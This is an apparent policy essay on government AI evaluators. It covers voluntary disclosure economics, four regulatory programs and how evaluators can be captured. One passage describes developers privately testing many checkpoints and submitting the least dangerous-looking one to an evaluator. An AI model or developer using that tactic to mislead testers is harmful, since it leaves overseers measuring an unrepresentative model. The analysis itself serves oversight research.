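The center's choice of models is hard to explain on security grounds alone. A developer cannot fix a flaw in copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and criminals can use a report that ranks GLM-5.3 first to choose which model to download. A developer can fix a closed model on its own servers, so it is safer to publish the model's flaws afterward. Yet the center kept reporting on open-weight Chinese models and not on the weaknesses of closed American ones. Officials could reply that companies need warnings about models they might install. They could also argue that the strongest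 American models are the most dangerous to discuss, but the center published Mythos Preview's hacking scores in July, so officials evidently did not consider every result about that model too sensitive.

Jake Taylor, who established the US center and now runs Axiomatic AI, argued after the summer's hacking incidents that safety benchmarks should be public. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) warns that AI's abilities are growing faster than anyone's capacity to check them. The Federation of American Scientists similarly wants verifiable evidence rather than trust in institutions. Public benchmarks alone would not meet both aims; evaluators also need to keep some questions private and publish an account of the results.

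Secrecy also changes who can use a test as leverage. If only the White House and a few agencies see a bad result, customers can't react to it and Congress may not know it exists. The White House can still act on it, as it could when it restricted Anthropic's models in June. A developer then has more reason to stay on good terms with the president's advisers than to satisfy the testers.

A short public record could restore some of the evaluator's leverage with little risk to security. For each major model, it would list when the evaluator received it, when it was released, which risks testers examined, and whether the developer refused anything they asked for. The record would have to omit unfixed flaws, because even a general description could help attackers find them. But a developer that gave the evaluator only two days of access before release, or none, would have to explain that to its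 customers.

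## Voluntary disclosure in other industries

A public record of refusals would put pressure on a developer only if readers took a refusal as a bad sign. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that buyers should treat a company's silence as a bad sign, and that a company that knows how good its product is will therefore reveal almost everything, even if no law requires it. If that held for AI, a government evaluator would hardly need legal powers. Governments have tried voluntary disclosure in several other industries, mostly with disappointing results.

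### Why silence should look bad

Suppose the quality of a product varies evenly from 0 to 100 across firms. Each firm knows its own quality, but buyers don't, so they pay a price equal to the quality they expect. A firm can prove its quality at no cost or say nothing, but it can't lie.

If every firm stayed silent, buyers would expect a quality of 50 and pay 50. A firm with a quality of 80 would gain 30 by proving it, and every other firm above 50 would gain too. Once they all do, the remaining silent firms range in quality from 0 to 50, and buyers will pay them only 25. A firm with a quality of 40 would then gain by disclosing too. The price paid to silent firms falls to 12.5, then to 6.25. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst firm has nothing to gain by disclosing.

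In AI, the developer with the best safeguards would invite testers to set itself apart. The second-best developer would follow so that customers didn't mistake it for the worst, and soon almost every developer would take part.

The theory assumes that buyers know the firm has information, notice when it keeps quiet, and draw the right conclusion. It also assumes that the firm can prove what it says and that disclosure is free. A government test helps with proof, because the developer doesn't write the result. But British customers often can't tell when a developer is keeping quiet, because ministers won't say which models the UK institute has received.

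### When disclosure is costly, or there is nothing to disclose

In 1983, the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia studied what happens when disclosure has a cost. Suppose it costs 10 in the example. A firm now speaks only if its quality, minus 10, is more than buyers pay a silent firm. If all firms below some cutoff t stay silent, their average quality is t/2, so the firm exactly at the cutoff is indifferent when

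t − 10 = t/2

which gives t = 20. Every firm below 20 stays silent, and buyers pay each of them 10. A firm with a quality of 19 knows that buyers undervalue it by 9, but correcting them would cost 10.

If quality is spread evenly, the cutoff is twice the cost of disclosure. At a cost of 30, every firm below 60 stays silent, and at 50 nobody discloses. Delay, staff time and the risk of a leak have the same effect on AI developers, so a mediocre model may go untested even though it has no terrible flaw. An evaluator can bring in more developers by making its tests less of a burden. Halving the cost from 10 to 5 would lower the cutoff from 20 to 10.

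Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that a silent firm may have no information to disclose. Suppose disclosure is free again, but a quarter of firms have never measured their quality. Buyers can't tell those firms from the ones hiding bad results. The firms that never measured have an average quality of 50, which raises the price buyers will pay for a silent firm's product. Firms that know their quality is below about 33 therefore stay silent, and they make up half of all silent firms.

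For AI, the bigger problem is probably that developers often don't have the information to disclose. Studies with human participants are slow and expensive, so a developer can often say truthfully that it never measured how much its model would help a novice make a weapon. A law requiring firms to disclose whatever they know might not help. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1985 that such a rule can discourage firms from testing at all, because a firm that has never run a test has nothing to report. A government evaluator can avoid this problem by running its own tests, if the developer gives it access.

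### How people respond to silence

People may not be suspicious enough of silence, even when disclosure is free and everyone has information to disclose. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in a laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. In each round, a sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to a receiver, but couldn't lie about it. The receiver then guessed the number. The receiver earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more when the guess was higher.

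In theory, senders should reveal every number above 1, and receivers should guess 1 when a sender stays silent. In the experiment, senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about hidden numbers unless they got repeated feedback. Suppose senders hide every 1 and 2 and show the rest. The best guess after a silence is then 1.5, but if receivers guess 2.5, a sender with a 2 does better by hiding it. Jin and colleagues found that senders' beliefs about receivers' guesses were accurate on average, so those who withheld numbers had mostly judged receivers correctly.

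Choosing an AI supplier is very different from playing a guessing game for small payments, and a bank with a team of security experts may be more suspicious than a volunteer in a laboratory. But the bank also gets very little feedback, because it will rarely find out what a test that never took place would have shown.

Behaviour outside the laboratory looks similar. Film studios decide whether to let critics see a film before it opens, much as developers decide whether to let evaluators see a model before release. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo found in 2012 that American films withheld from critics took 10% to 30% more at the box office than similar films screened for them. Audiences apparently didn't realise how bad a sign the missing reviews were. Alan Mathios studied salad dressings before and after the United States made nutrition labels compulsory in 1994. Before the law, low-fat dressings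 carried labels but most fattier ones didn't. Once every bottle had a label, the fattiest dressings lost market share, which suggests shoppers had not understood what a missing label meant.

An article on VoxEU, a policy site for economists, summarizes the laboratory work and concludes that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence". This is another reason for an evaluator to publish refusals.

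### Four voluntary programs

American and British agencies have run voluntary programs for banks, chemicals, vehicles and crops.

| Program | Who could stay out | Who took part | What the agency could examine | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision of US investment banks, 2004–2008 | Any bank, though European rules made that costly | All five of the large independent banks | Accounts, risk models and regular reports | The agency closed it during the financial crisis |
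| Reports on nanomaterials, UK from 2006 and US from 2008 | Any firm | 11 submitters in the UK and 29 in the US by late 2008 | What firms chose to send | Compulsory US reporting from 2017 |
| Safety self-assessments for automated vehicles, US from 2017 | Any firm | 26 companies on the current list | What firms chose to publish | It continues, with compulsory crash reports since 2021 |
| Safety consultations on genetically modified crops, US from the 1990s | Any developer | Nearly all developers | Summaries of the developer's own tests | It continues |

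### Investment banks, 2004–2008

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulated the parts of American investment banks that traded securities for customers, but it had no specific legal authority over their parent companies. In 2004, it created the Consolidated Supervised Entities program. A bank that joined agreed to let the SEC supervise the whole group. In return, its trading arm could use mathematical models instead of the standard rule to calculate how much capital it needed as a cushion against losses.

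According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), banks joined because they wanted more favourable treatment of their capital and because a European Union rule would have restricted their European business unless an American regulator supervised the whole group. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley joined. Citigroup and JP Morgan also used the new capital method, but the Federal Reserve already supervised them.

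The SEC got far more access than any AI evaluator is known to have. It could inspect the books of the parent company and of any affiliate that had no other main regulator. The banks sent it regular financial reports and had to warn it if their capital fell near a set limit. The SEC had few staff for this work. About 13 people monitored the banks in teams of three, and another seven carried out inspections.

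The SEC's staff still noticed much of what was wrong at Bear Stearns. They knew that the bank's holdings of mortgage securities had grown beyond its internal limits and that it had borrowed heavily (its assets were about 33 times its capital). They also knew that the team checking its mortgage risks was short-staffed, sometimes lacked expertise, and worked so close to the traders that its independence was in doubt. The SEC Office of Inspector General found that the agency made no effort to limit the mortgage holdings or reduce the borrowing. An outside expert found no sign that the agency had pressed the bank to raise more capital before March 2008.

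Bear Stearns met the program's capital and liquidity requirements throughout, including in the week it collapsed. Lenders stopped renewing even loans backed by good collateral, a possibility the program's requirements did not account for. On 16 March 2008, JP Morgan agreed to buy the bank with help from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The SEC had no firms left to supervise under the program after September, when Lehman announced its bankruptcy, Merrill agreed to a sale, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley won approval to become bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve.

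In the *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), SEC chairman Christopher Cox said the financial crisis had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work". He blamed the program's design, arguing that banks' freedom to leave whenever they liked weakened the SEC's mandate.

Cox had an obvious interest in blaming the law rather than his staff. A bank that left the program would have lost its capital treatment and faced trouble in Europe, so the SEC had some bargaining power. It gave part of this up by approving four of the five banks for the new capital method before finishing their inspections, so they had the main benefit before the SEC knew what it would find. Compulsory supervision did not guarantee success either. Citigroup, which the Federal Reserve supervised, needed a government rescue in November 2008. The inspector general did not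 try to show that the program's failings caused Bear Stearns to collapse.

I would be careful about drawing a direct parallel with AI.

 

Unlike a bank's capital, the danger a model poses has no agreed measure. The SEC also had a valuable exemption to offer, and the US center has nothing like it. But the case shows that an agency can see a danger clearly and still do nothing about it. An AI evaluator with full access to a model's weights could do the same if nobody expects it to act on what it finds.

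### Nanomaterials, 2006–2017

Nanomaterials have structures between about 1 and 100 nanometres across, and even the largest are roughly a thousandth the width of a human hair. At this size, a familiar substance can become stronger or more reactive. In the mid-2000s, regulators knew little about how these changes might affect health.

Britain tried voluntary reporting first. Defra, the environment department, wanted evidence for "a more informed debate about the nature of appropriate controls", so companies were supplying material that might justify regulating them. At the launch in September 2006, the minister, Lord Rooker, said it was critical that as many organisations as possible take part, according to Chemistry World's *UK Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs launches voluntary reporting scheme*. A year later, the department had received nine submissions, seven from industry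 and two from universities, with none in the latest quarter. Bergeson, a lawyer who followed the scheme, reported that an advisory committee blamed unclear guidance and recommended telling companies more precisely what to send. The total eventually reached 11.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started its own program in January 2008. To promote it, staff contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations and spoke at over 30 meetings. In the basic part of the program, EPA asked firms for information they already had. In a second part, it asked them to help pay for new tests. According to EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009), 29 companies and associations had sent information on 123 materials by December 2008, but only four companies had agreed to help with testing.

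To find out what was missing, the agency compared the submissions with two public databases of nanomaterials and products containing them. It identified 91 existing chemicals that firms were probably selling in nanoscale form, and the program had received information on 28 of them. It estimated that firms had not reported about 90% of the individual materials likely to be on sale. That estimate is rough, because the databases included foreign suppliers and relied on unverified claims, but even if it were far off, most of the materials would still have gone unreported.

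The submissions also left out much of what the agency most needed. Companies readily described their materials and how they used them, but very few sent studies of toxicity or of what happened to the materials in the environment. Some of those studies probably didn't exist, which is Dye's problem again. EPA still called the program a success, and it did learn some things sooner than it otherwise would have. *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data* (2009), by the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, uses the same figures to argue that the program failed. The campaigners had the better argument on whether the public could rely on voluntary reports.

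Firms that were unsure of their legal position had a good reason to send nothing, because doing so let them avoid attention. The submissions helped the agency identify several companies that should already have filed compulsory notices for their carbon nanotubes and fullerenes, which the law treated as new chemicals. An AI developer faces a similar choice if a voluntary test might reveal that it has broken a promise or a law.

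A company had to file a compulsory notice before it made or imported a new chemical, and the agency could respond by restricting uses, requiring respirators or ordering tests. Between 2005 and January 2009, it received more than 50 such notices for nanomaterials. EPA's *Control of Nanoscale Materials under the Toxic Substances Control Act* now reports a total of over 160. The notice requirement did not cover nanoscale forms of chemicals that were already on the official inventory, and EPA set up the voluntary program mainly to learn about those forms.

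Both governments received advice to go further. The Royal Society's *S&T Committee (Lords): Nanotechnologies and food* records that the society, Britain's national academy of sciences, recommended compulsory reporting. France introduced compulsory reporting in 2013 and received thousands of declarations in the first year, though several firms in a supply chain could declare the same material.

The American agency proposed a compulsory rule in 2015 and completed it in January 2017. EPA's *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials* (2017) requires companies to report a material's identity, production volume, uses, and any safety information they have or can reasonably obtain. The agency expected this to take industry about 360,000 hours in the first year and cost $27.8m. Firms don't have to repeat information they gave under the voluntary program, a small reward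 for taking part. The rule came into force in August 2017 and gave existing producers a year to report, so a company that ignored the voluntary program in 2008 could wait about ten years before it had to provide this information.

Even the compulsory rule doesn't require new tests. A firm that has never studied a material's toxicity can comply by saying so. A duty on AI developers to hand over existing results wouldn't require new tests either, so a government evaluator would still need access to the models to run its own tests.

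The comparison with AI is weakest on the number of firms. The EPA didn't know who all the producers were, and some small ones may never have heard of the program. Governments know who the leading AI developers are, so none of them can claim to be unaware of a request for access. But evaluators have a similar problem within each company, because they don't know which models exist. They also have no equivalent of the product databases the EPA could consult, since nobody publishes a list of unreleased models.

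### Automated vehicles, 2017 to the present

In September 2017, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, published voluntary guidance for companies developing self-driving vehicles. The guidance listed 12 safety areas, such as how a vehicle detects objects and what it does after a crash. NHTSA also encouraged each company to publish a self-assessment explaining its approach.

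NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* collection notice describes the self-assessment as a chance for companies to "showcase their approach to safety" without revealing proprietary information. A company could choose its own methods and leave out its test results. The agency did not check the self-assessments, and NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* index states that a listing is not a federal endorsement.

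At first, only Waymo published a safety self-assessment for its self-driving cars. *Companies’ Failure to Publish Robot Car Safety Self-Assessments*, by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, treated the lack of others as proof that voluntary standards had failed, and compared Waymo's document to marketing. Others followed, and by the start of 2019 NHTSA was praising 12 companies, including Apple, Ford and Uber, for publishing assessments. The current index lists 26. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, called the approach "highly effective" and pointed to the nearly 30 developers that had published.

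The number of documents is a poor measure of what the public learned. Uber published its self-assessment in November 2018, eight months after one of its test vehicles killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. A year later, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that NHTSA require the self-assessments and evaluate them. The board investigates accidents but can't make rules, and NHTSA kept the self-assessments voluntary.

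Instead, NHTSA used a power it already had to order more than 100 companies, on 29 June 2021, to report certain crashes that happened while an automated system was in use or shortly after someone had switched it off. Companies had to report the most serious crashes within a day of learning about them, and could be fined about $23,000 a day if they didn't. The order covered both self-driving vehicles and driver-assistance systems, which still need a human to pay attention. NHTSA loosened the deadline in 2025, but reporting is still compulsory.

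In June 2022, the agency published roughly the first ten months of reports. They covered 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems, 273 of them in Teslas, and 130 involving automated driving systems. Tesla is not on the current list of self-assessments. The voluntary guidance didn't cover driver assistance, so Tesla wasn't expected to publish anything about the system in those cars, even voluntarily. How a company classified its own product affected what it was expected to disclose, as with Google's "experimental" label for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

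The crash figures don't show which system is safest, because they don't include miles driven and because a carmaker whose vehicles automatically send it data will learn about more crashes than one whose vehicles don't. But the figures gave the agency specific events to investigate, which no self-assessment had done.

Companies can also withhold information when reporting is compulsory. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company later agreed to pay the agency a $1.5m penalty, and a $500,000 fine to settle a criminal case over a false report. General Motors had a self-assessment on the voluntary list, but an omission from that document would have carried no comparable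 penalty.

Vehicles are easier to oversee than AI models in one important way. Crashes happen in public, often with witnesses and a police report, so a company that hides one runs a real risk that someone will notice. If a model helps a criminal write malicious code, the developer may be the only party able to link the code to the model. Crash reports also arrive after the harm, while AI evaluators want to find dangers before release. The most useful difference to compare is that NHTSA could require companies to report by issuing an order, without waiting for Congress, while the US center can't.

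### Genetically modified crops, 1992 to the present

The FDA has run the most successful of these programs, measured by participation. Its 1992 policy on new plant varieties treated food from genetically modified crops much like other food. In most cases developers did not need approval, but the FDA encouraged them to consult it before selling these foods.

In a consultation, the developer describes the genetic change and summarises tests comparing the new crop's nutrients, natural toxins and possible allergens with those of an ordinary variety of the same plant. FDA scientists ask questions and may request more data. At the end, the agency sends a letter, which is not an approval, saying that it has no further questions at that time and reminding the developer of its responsibility for the food's safety.

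Developers have completed well over 150 consultations with the FDA, which has said it believes the developers of essentially all genetically modified crops on the American market took part. In 2001, the agency proposed requiring developers to notify it at least 120 days before sale. It never finalized the rule, but participation stayed high.

A voluntary review can have high participation but limited scrutiny. The FDA doesn't test the crops itself, and it normally sees summaries rather than raw data. *Genetically Modified Foods*, a 2002 report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found the tests adequate but recommended that the FDA randomly check companies' raw data. Doug Gurian-Sherman, then at a consumer group, reviewed a sample of submissions in 2003 and found that in some cases companies had not provided extra data the FDA requested. They could decline because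 the process was voluntary. Similarly, an AI developer can give an evaluator access to every model but refuse to turn off the safeguards.

Nobody knows how much the consultations have improved safety. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the evidence in 2016 and found no sign that existing genetically modified foods were riskier to eat than conventional ones. But that finding doesn't show whether the consultations ever caught a problem.

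### Why crop developers took part

The FDA had strong legal powers behind its invitation. A substance added to food needs the agency's approval unless qualified experts generally recognise it as safe. A crop developer may make that judgment itself, but if the FDA disagrees, it can treat the food as illegal and go to court to have it seized. A developer that skipped the consultation would risk its whole product on its own reading of the law. The FDA does require approval for genetically modified animals, and the company behind a fast-growing salmon waited about 20 years for it, so crop developers could see that the voluntary process was a good alternative.

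But legal powers can't be the whole explanation. The EPA could have required reports and tests on nanomaterials in 2008, and it told companies a year later that it was considering doing so. NHTSA could already order recalls of dangerous vehicles when companies' self-assessments were still thin. Many companies still gave these agencies little or no information. Companies may not fear a power that an agency seldom uses, much as a bill that seems unlikely to pass adds little to the threat of legislation.

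Crop developers also had to satisfy their buyers. Grain from thousands of farms ends up in the same silos, trains and ships, so one unwanted variety can contaminate a whole shipment. In 2000, testers found taco shells containing traces of StarLink, a modified corn that regulators had approved only for animal feed, and food companies recalled about 300 products. In 2013, China began rejecting American corn that contained a Syngenta variety approved in the United States but not yet in China. Farmers sued over the fall in prices, and Syngenta settled for about $1.5bn. Losses like these give grain companies a strong reason to refuse a crop whose developer hasn't finished the usual reviews.

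Most crop developers also needed permission from other authorities. The Department of Agriculture controlled field trials, the EPA had to register crops that produced their own pesticide, and importing countries ran their own approvals. Developers therefore had to produce most of the safety data anyway, and giving the FDA a summary cost little extra. This corresponds to the example with quality from 0 to 100 when disclosure costs close to nothing and a seller who stays silent gets a very low price.

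The investment banks had a comparable reason to join the SEC's program. European regulators threatened to restrict any bank that lacked a supervisor for the whole group, so a bank that stayed out would have lost access to part of its market. No customer or foreign government seems to have demanded a nanomaterial report or a vehicle self-assessment in the same way. In these four cases, nearly everyone took part when someone other than the agency could shut non-participants out of a market. The threat of exclusion explains the pattern better than legal authority does, though four cases are too few to prove a rule, and the crop and banking industries were also unusually concentrated, which made full participation easier to achieve.

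AI developers have so far faced little of this outside pressure to have their models tested. A company can buy access to a model without asking whether a government has tested it, and an untested model doesn't contaminate anyone else's product as StarLink did. Courts have not settled how far a developer is liable when someone uses its model to cause harm, so a developer might owe nothing even if its model helped with a cyberattack. Syngenta, by contrast, paid about $1.5bn over corn that nobody claimed was unsafe to eat.

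The comparison with AI is even weaker on technical grounds. FDA scientists can compare a new corn variety with ordinary corn, which people have eaten for thousands of years. A frontier model has no equivalent with a long safety record, and its developer may change it several times a year. Crop developers spend years on a new variety, so a few months of consultation delays them very little, but an AI developer in a race could see a rival release a new model in that time.

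Private buyers could still create some of the pressure that grain companies did. If a large insurer stopped covering losses from AI agents unless a government evaluator had tested the underlying model before release, banks and hospitals that wanted insurance would ask developers for proof of testing. A developer that refused would lose sales. The evaluator would need to confirm publicly that it had tested the model and for which risks, because otherwise the insurer would have to rely on the developer's word.

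## How an evaluator can be captured

An insurer could rely on a government test only if the evaluator worked for the public and not for the developer. Economists call it regulatory capture when a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees. Most of the theory is about regulators, which can write rules and impose fines. But an evaluator without those powers can still serve a developer by softening a report, skipping an awkward test or keeping quiet about a refusal of access.

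### Telling capture from cooperation

Some definitions of capture are too broad to be very useful here. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a 2006 review by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, whose broad definition covers any process through which special interests affect what the state does. By that definition, a developer captures an evaluator whenever the testers follow the developer's good advice on running its model.

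*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture more narrowly. The outcome must go against the public interest, and industry influence must have caused it.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a higher standard of proof in their 2013 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Anyone who alleges capture should first state what the public interest requires, in terms others can dispute, and then show that policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted. They should also show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to cause it. Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where regulation still helps but less than it should. Government tests have led developers to fix flaws, so only weak capture seems plausible for evaluators so far.

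In February 2025, the British government dropped "safety" from its institute's name and signed a memorandum with Anthropic in the same week. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reported the two together, and the timing looks suspicious. Rost argues that the change removed civil society's concerns from the institute's scope and left affected people with fewer ways to contest its work. That may well be a loss to the public. But there is no public evidence that Anthropic asked for the change, and it's unclear what the company would gain from an institute that tested less for bias but just as rigorously for weapons risks. Britain was also moving closer to the new American administration, and both countries had just declined to sign the Paris AI summit's statement. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this isn't a proven case of capture.

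### Jobs and money

The oldest theory of capture is about material rewards. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries acquire regulation much as they buy other things. A favourable rule is worth a lot to a few companies and costs each member of the public very little, so the companies try harder to get it than the public tries to stop it.

In 1991, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole explained how a company could capture an agency. In their model, the agency sometimes learns a fact that the company wants to hide, and the legislature can't tell whether the agency has learned it, so the company can reward officials for their silence. Suppose that silence is worth G to the company. Disguised rewards, such as a future job, are inefficient, so only a fraction k of what the company spends benefits the officials. The company can therefore offer them a benefit of at most k × G, and the legislature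 has to make honest reporting worth more than that.

If a bad test result would cost a developer $50m and k is 0.1, honest reporting would have to be worth $5m to the officials. No government is likely to pay that. It could instead lower k by restricting the jobs officials can take after they leave, or require them to publish every result by a fixed date so that they have less opportunity to suppress one in exchange for a favor.

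Studies have found mixed evidence on whether officials favor firms that might hire them. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and three co-authors found in 2015 that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who went on to defend companies against the agency had generally been tougher enforcers, perhaps because toughness showed their skill. A tester can also show skill by breaking a model's safeguards, so the hope of a job at OpenAI might make the tester work harder. A director who decides what to publish is in a position more like the patent examiner's and might favor a prospective employer.

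Several senior people have moved from government to Anthropic. Elizabeth Kelly, the US center's founding director, oversaw the first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic before leaving in February 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025). She is now Anthropic's head of Beneficial Deployments (Concordia, *Elizabeth Kelly*). Matt Clifford, who helped build the taskforce that became the UK institute, also joined Anthropic and gave up the chair of ARIA, a British research funding agency. Nobody has alleged that he did anything improper, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister when Britain founded the institute, sought official advice about a paid role as senior adviser to Anthropic (ACOBA, *Business Appointment Application*, 2025).

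Evaluators also hire from developers. Markson reported in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* that Jade Leung, whom the UK institute hired from OpenAI, had also become the prime minister's adviser. Paul Christiano, the US center's head of AI safety, formerly led OpenAI's work on aligning models.

Hiring an evaluator's staff can help a developer even if everyone behaves honestly, because former staff know how the evaluator designs its tests and which ones it tends to skip. Writing about Clifford's move, openDemocracy called the effect of such hires a "'soft' yet insidious corruption of public life". That goes further than the evidence, since there is no public sign that any of these people softened a test. Some staff also leave for other kinds of work. A research director who had come from DeepMind wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that the next step was a new nonprofit.

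### Information that only the developer has

The law professor Wendy Wagner wrote in 2010 about "information capture", in which companies overwhelm an agency with technical material. American agencies have to consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, so they can't ignore this material. This came up as a problem in AI policy in only one of the 17 interviews that Wei and colleagues conducted. In nine, experts complained that companies withhold important information or release only what suits them. *Law Proofing the Future* cites a 2025 argument by Thomas Metcalf that information asymmetry, rapid innovation and concentrated resources together make AI especially prone to capture.

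A developer can mislead an evaluator through its choice of models even if every test is honest. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) recounts that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants are equally good but each score has a typical random error of 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average. A developer facing a government test could privately test several checkpoints and submit the one that looked least dangerous, in which case the evaluator would accurately measure an unrepresentative model.

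The evaluator also needs the developer's goodwill to see the next model. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites a warning from Araujo, Fort and Guest that evaluators must work closely with companies to get access, which risks capture and reduces the appetite for tougher enforcement. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued more generally in the early 1990s that repeated dealings and wide discretion help a regulator and a company build trust but also make it easier for them to collude.

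A developer can influence an evaluator without threatening anyone. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 soon after the UK institute's July 2026 incident with Mythos 5, someone at the institute could easily have wondered whether the incident was the reason. It probably wasn't, given the White House's reported request. But an official who suspects a connection has a reason to word the next report more gently.

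The best evidence against capture is the institute's frank report on the July incident, because the institute could have cited security as a reason to say nothing. Evaluators funded by industry fees would depend on developers for money as well as access. However, when *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* simulated such evaluators, average safety investment fell only slightly.

### A shared outlook

In 2013, James Kwak, another law professor, described a form of capture that requires neither rewards nor threats. He argued that before the 2008 financial crisis, American bank regulators accepted the industry's view of finance partly because they identified with bankers, admired them or moved in the same circles. This kind of capture is very hard to prove because the officials sincerely believe the industry's view.

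Experts in seven of Wei and colleagues' interviews worried about the influence of status, such as officials' deference to famous executives and technical experts. None suggested that officials identified with the AI industry as Kwak's regulators had with finance. But the interviews were about policymakers in general. Evaluators recruit from the developers, so their staff probably share more of the developers' training, friendships and assumptions than most policymakers do. However, people who take a large pay cut to test models for a government may be unusually worried about what the companies are doing.

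*Reflections on AISI* praises the UK institute as "so uniformly filled with people taking AI seriously". This probably helps its work, but people who agree about which dangers are serious may all overlook some other danger.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding private, independent evaluators in their companies with "employee-like" privileges. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), which reports the commitment, warns that ideology as well as industry can capture independent evaluation. Embedded evaluators could examine models that a company uses only internally, but they would also spend their days with the people whose work they were judging. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has the same problem with inspectors who work full-time at power plants, and it usually moves them within seven years. AI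 evaluators could rotate much faster, though each newcomer would need time to learn the company's systems.

### Britain's memoranda with developers

A government may also be lenient with a developer because it wants something else from the company. Britain has put testing and economic cooperation into the same documents. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which then housed the UK institute, signed three of them in 2025: the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities*, the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* and the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*.

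| Developer | Economic and public-service plans | Plans for the UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Better online government services, secure supply chains, support for start-ups | Continued joint research on capabilities and security risks |
| OpenAI, July | AI in government and business, new infrastructure, possible role in AI Growth Zones | Possible new programme for sharing technical information |
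| Google DeepMind, December | Gemini for government, a version for English schools, automated laboratories | Priority technical access to frontier models, more information sharing, joint research |

None of the memoranda is legally binding. The one with Google DeepMind lasts 36 months and has the most careful terms on conflicts of interest. It says that taking part will neither help nor hurt the company when it competes for government contracts, and that neither side intends to create a conflict over procurement. But no term covers a conflict over testing, which could arise if the institute found a serious flaw in Gemini while officials elsewhere in the department were negotiating with Google over a laboratory.

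The economic sums involved are far larger than the institute's spending. When it announced the Google DeepMind memorandum, DSIT (2025) said a wider technology pact with the United States had helped secure more than £24.25bn of private investment in November alone. That is roughly 370 times the institute's annual budget, though the figure covers many companies.

The government is also a customer. DSIT selected Anthropic to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website, so a damaging report on Claude could embarrass the department.

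Combining these subjects could strengthen or weaken the institute's position. Ministers could make their help with a data centre depend on better access to models, or a company could hint that the data centre might go to France if the tests became too awkward. There is no public evidence that either has happened. Google DeepMind's promise of priority access is the firmest of the three. About nine months earlier, Google had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing it. The wider partnership may have helped Britain get the promise. Anthropic's memorandum contained no such promise, and the company later withheld Mythos 5.1.

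The AI Security Institute signed its own research agreement with Google DeepMind on the same day. The institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes shared data and ideas, joint publications, and work on monitoring models' written reasoning for signs of misalignment. A team that publishes with a company may learn things it couldn't learn otherwise, but may also find it harder to criticise its co-authors. The institute could reduce that problem by assigning staff outside that team to test Google's models.

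Australia, like Britain, combines these subjects. Its government signed a memorandum with Anthropic that covers both the economic opportunities of AI and keeping Australians safe (Australian Government, 2026).

### What developers' lobbying has achieved

Developers can also lobby the politicians who set an evaluator's budget and powers. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of American lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% from 2022 to 2023, and that industry hired 85% of them in 2023.

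Their own study, from January and February 2024, predates the first American testing agreements. They held 17 anonymous interviews with experts from government, universities, think tanks and other groups, mostly in the United States. None worked for a company that developed general-purpose models. The interviewers showed them a table of ways companies can influence policy, then asked which ones mattered in AI and asked for examples. Agenda-setting, or influencing what officials discuss and how they frame it, came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, and influence through academics in 10.

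Most of the experts feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, the older worry that Stigler made famous. Most thought that industry had not yet captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence it had. The sample was small and not random, and the number of experts who mentioned a method doesn't measure how well it works.

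*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, published by Birhane, Angius and colleagues in June 2026, is a larger study of news coverage. It lists 27 mechanisms of capture and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 articles, 75 of which came from Reuters. The most common kinds were attempts to influence public debate and the avoidance of existing laws, including contested interpretations of copyright and privacy law. Birhane and colleagues describe capture as an emergency, but they did not try to measure its extent. Many of their instances would also fall short of Carpenter and Moss's standard, since a company can misread copyright law without changing what any regulator does. Neither study tested whether a government evaluator had altered its work to suit a developer.

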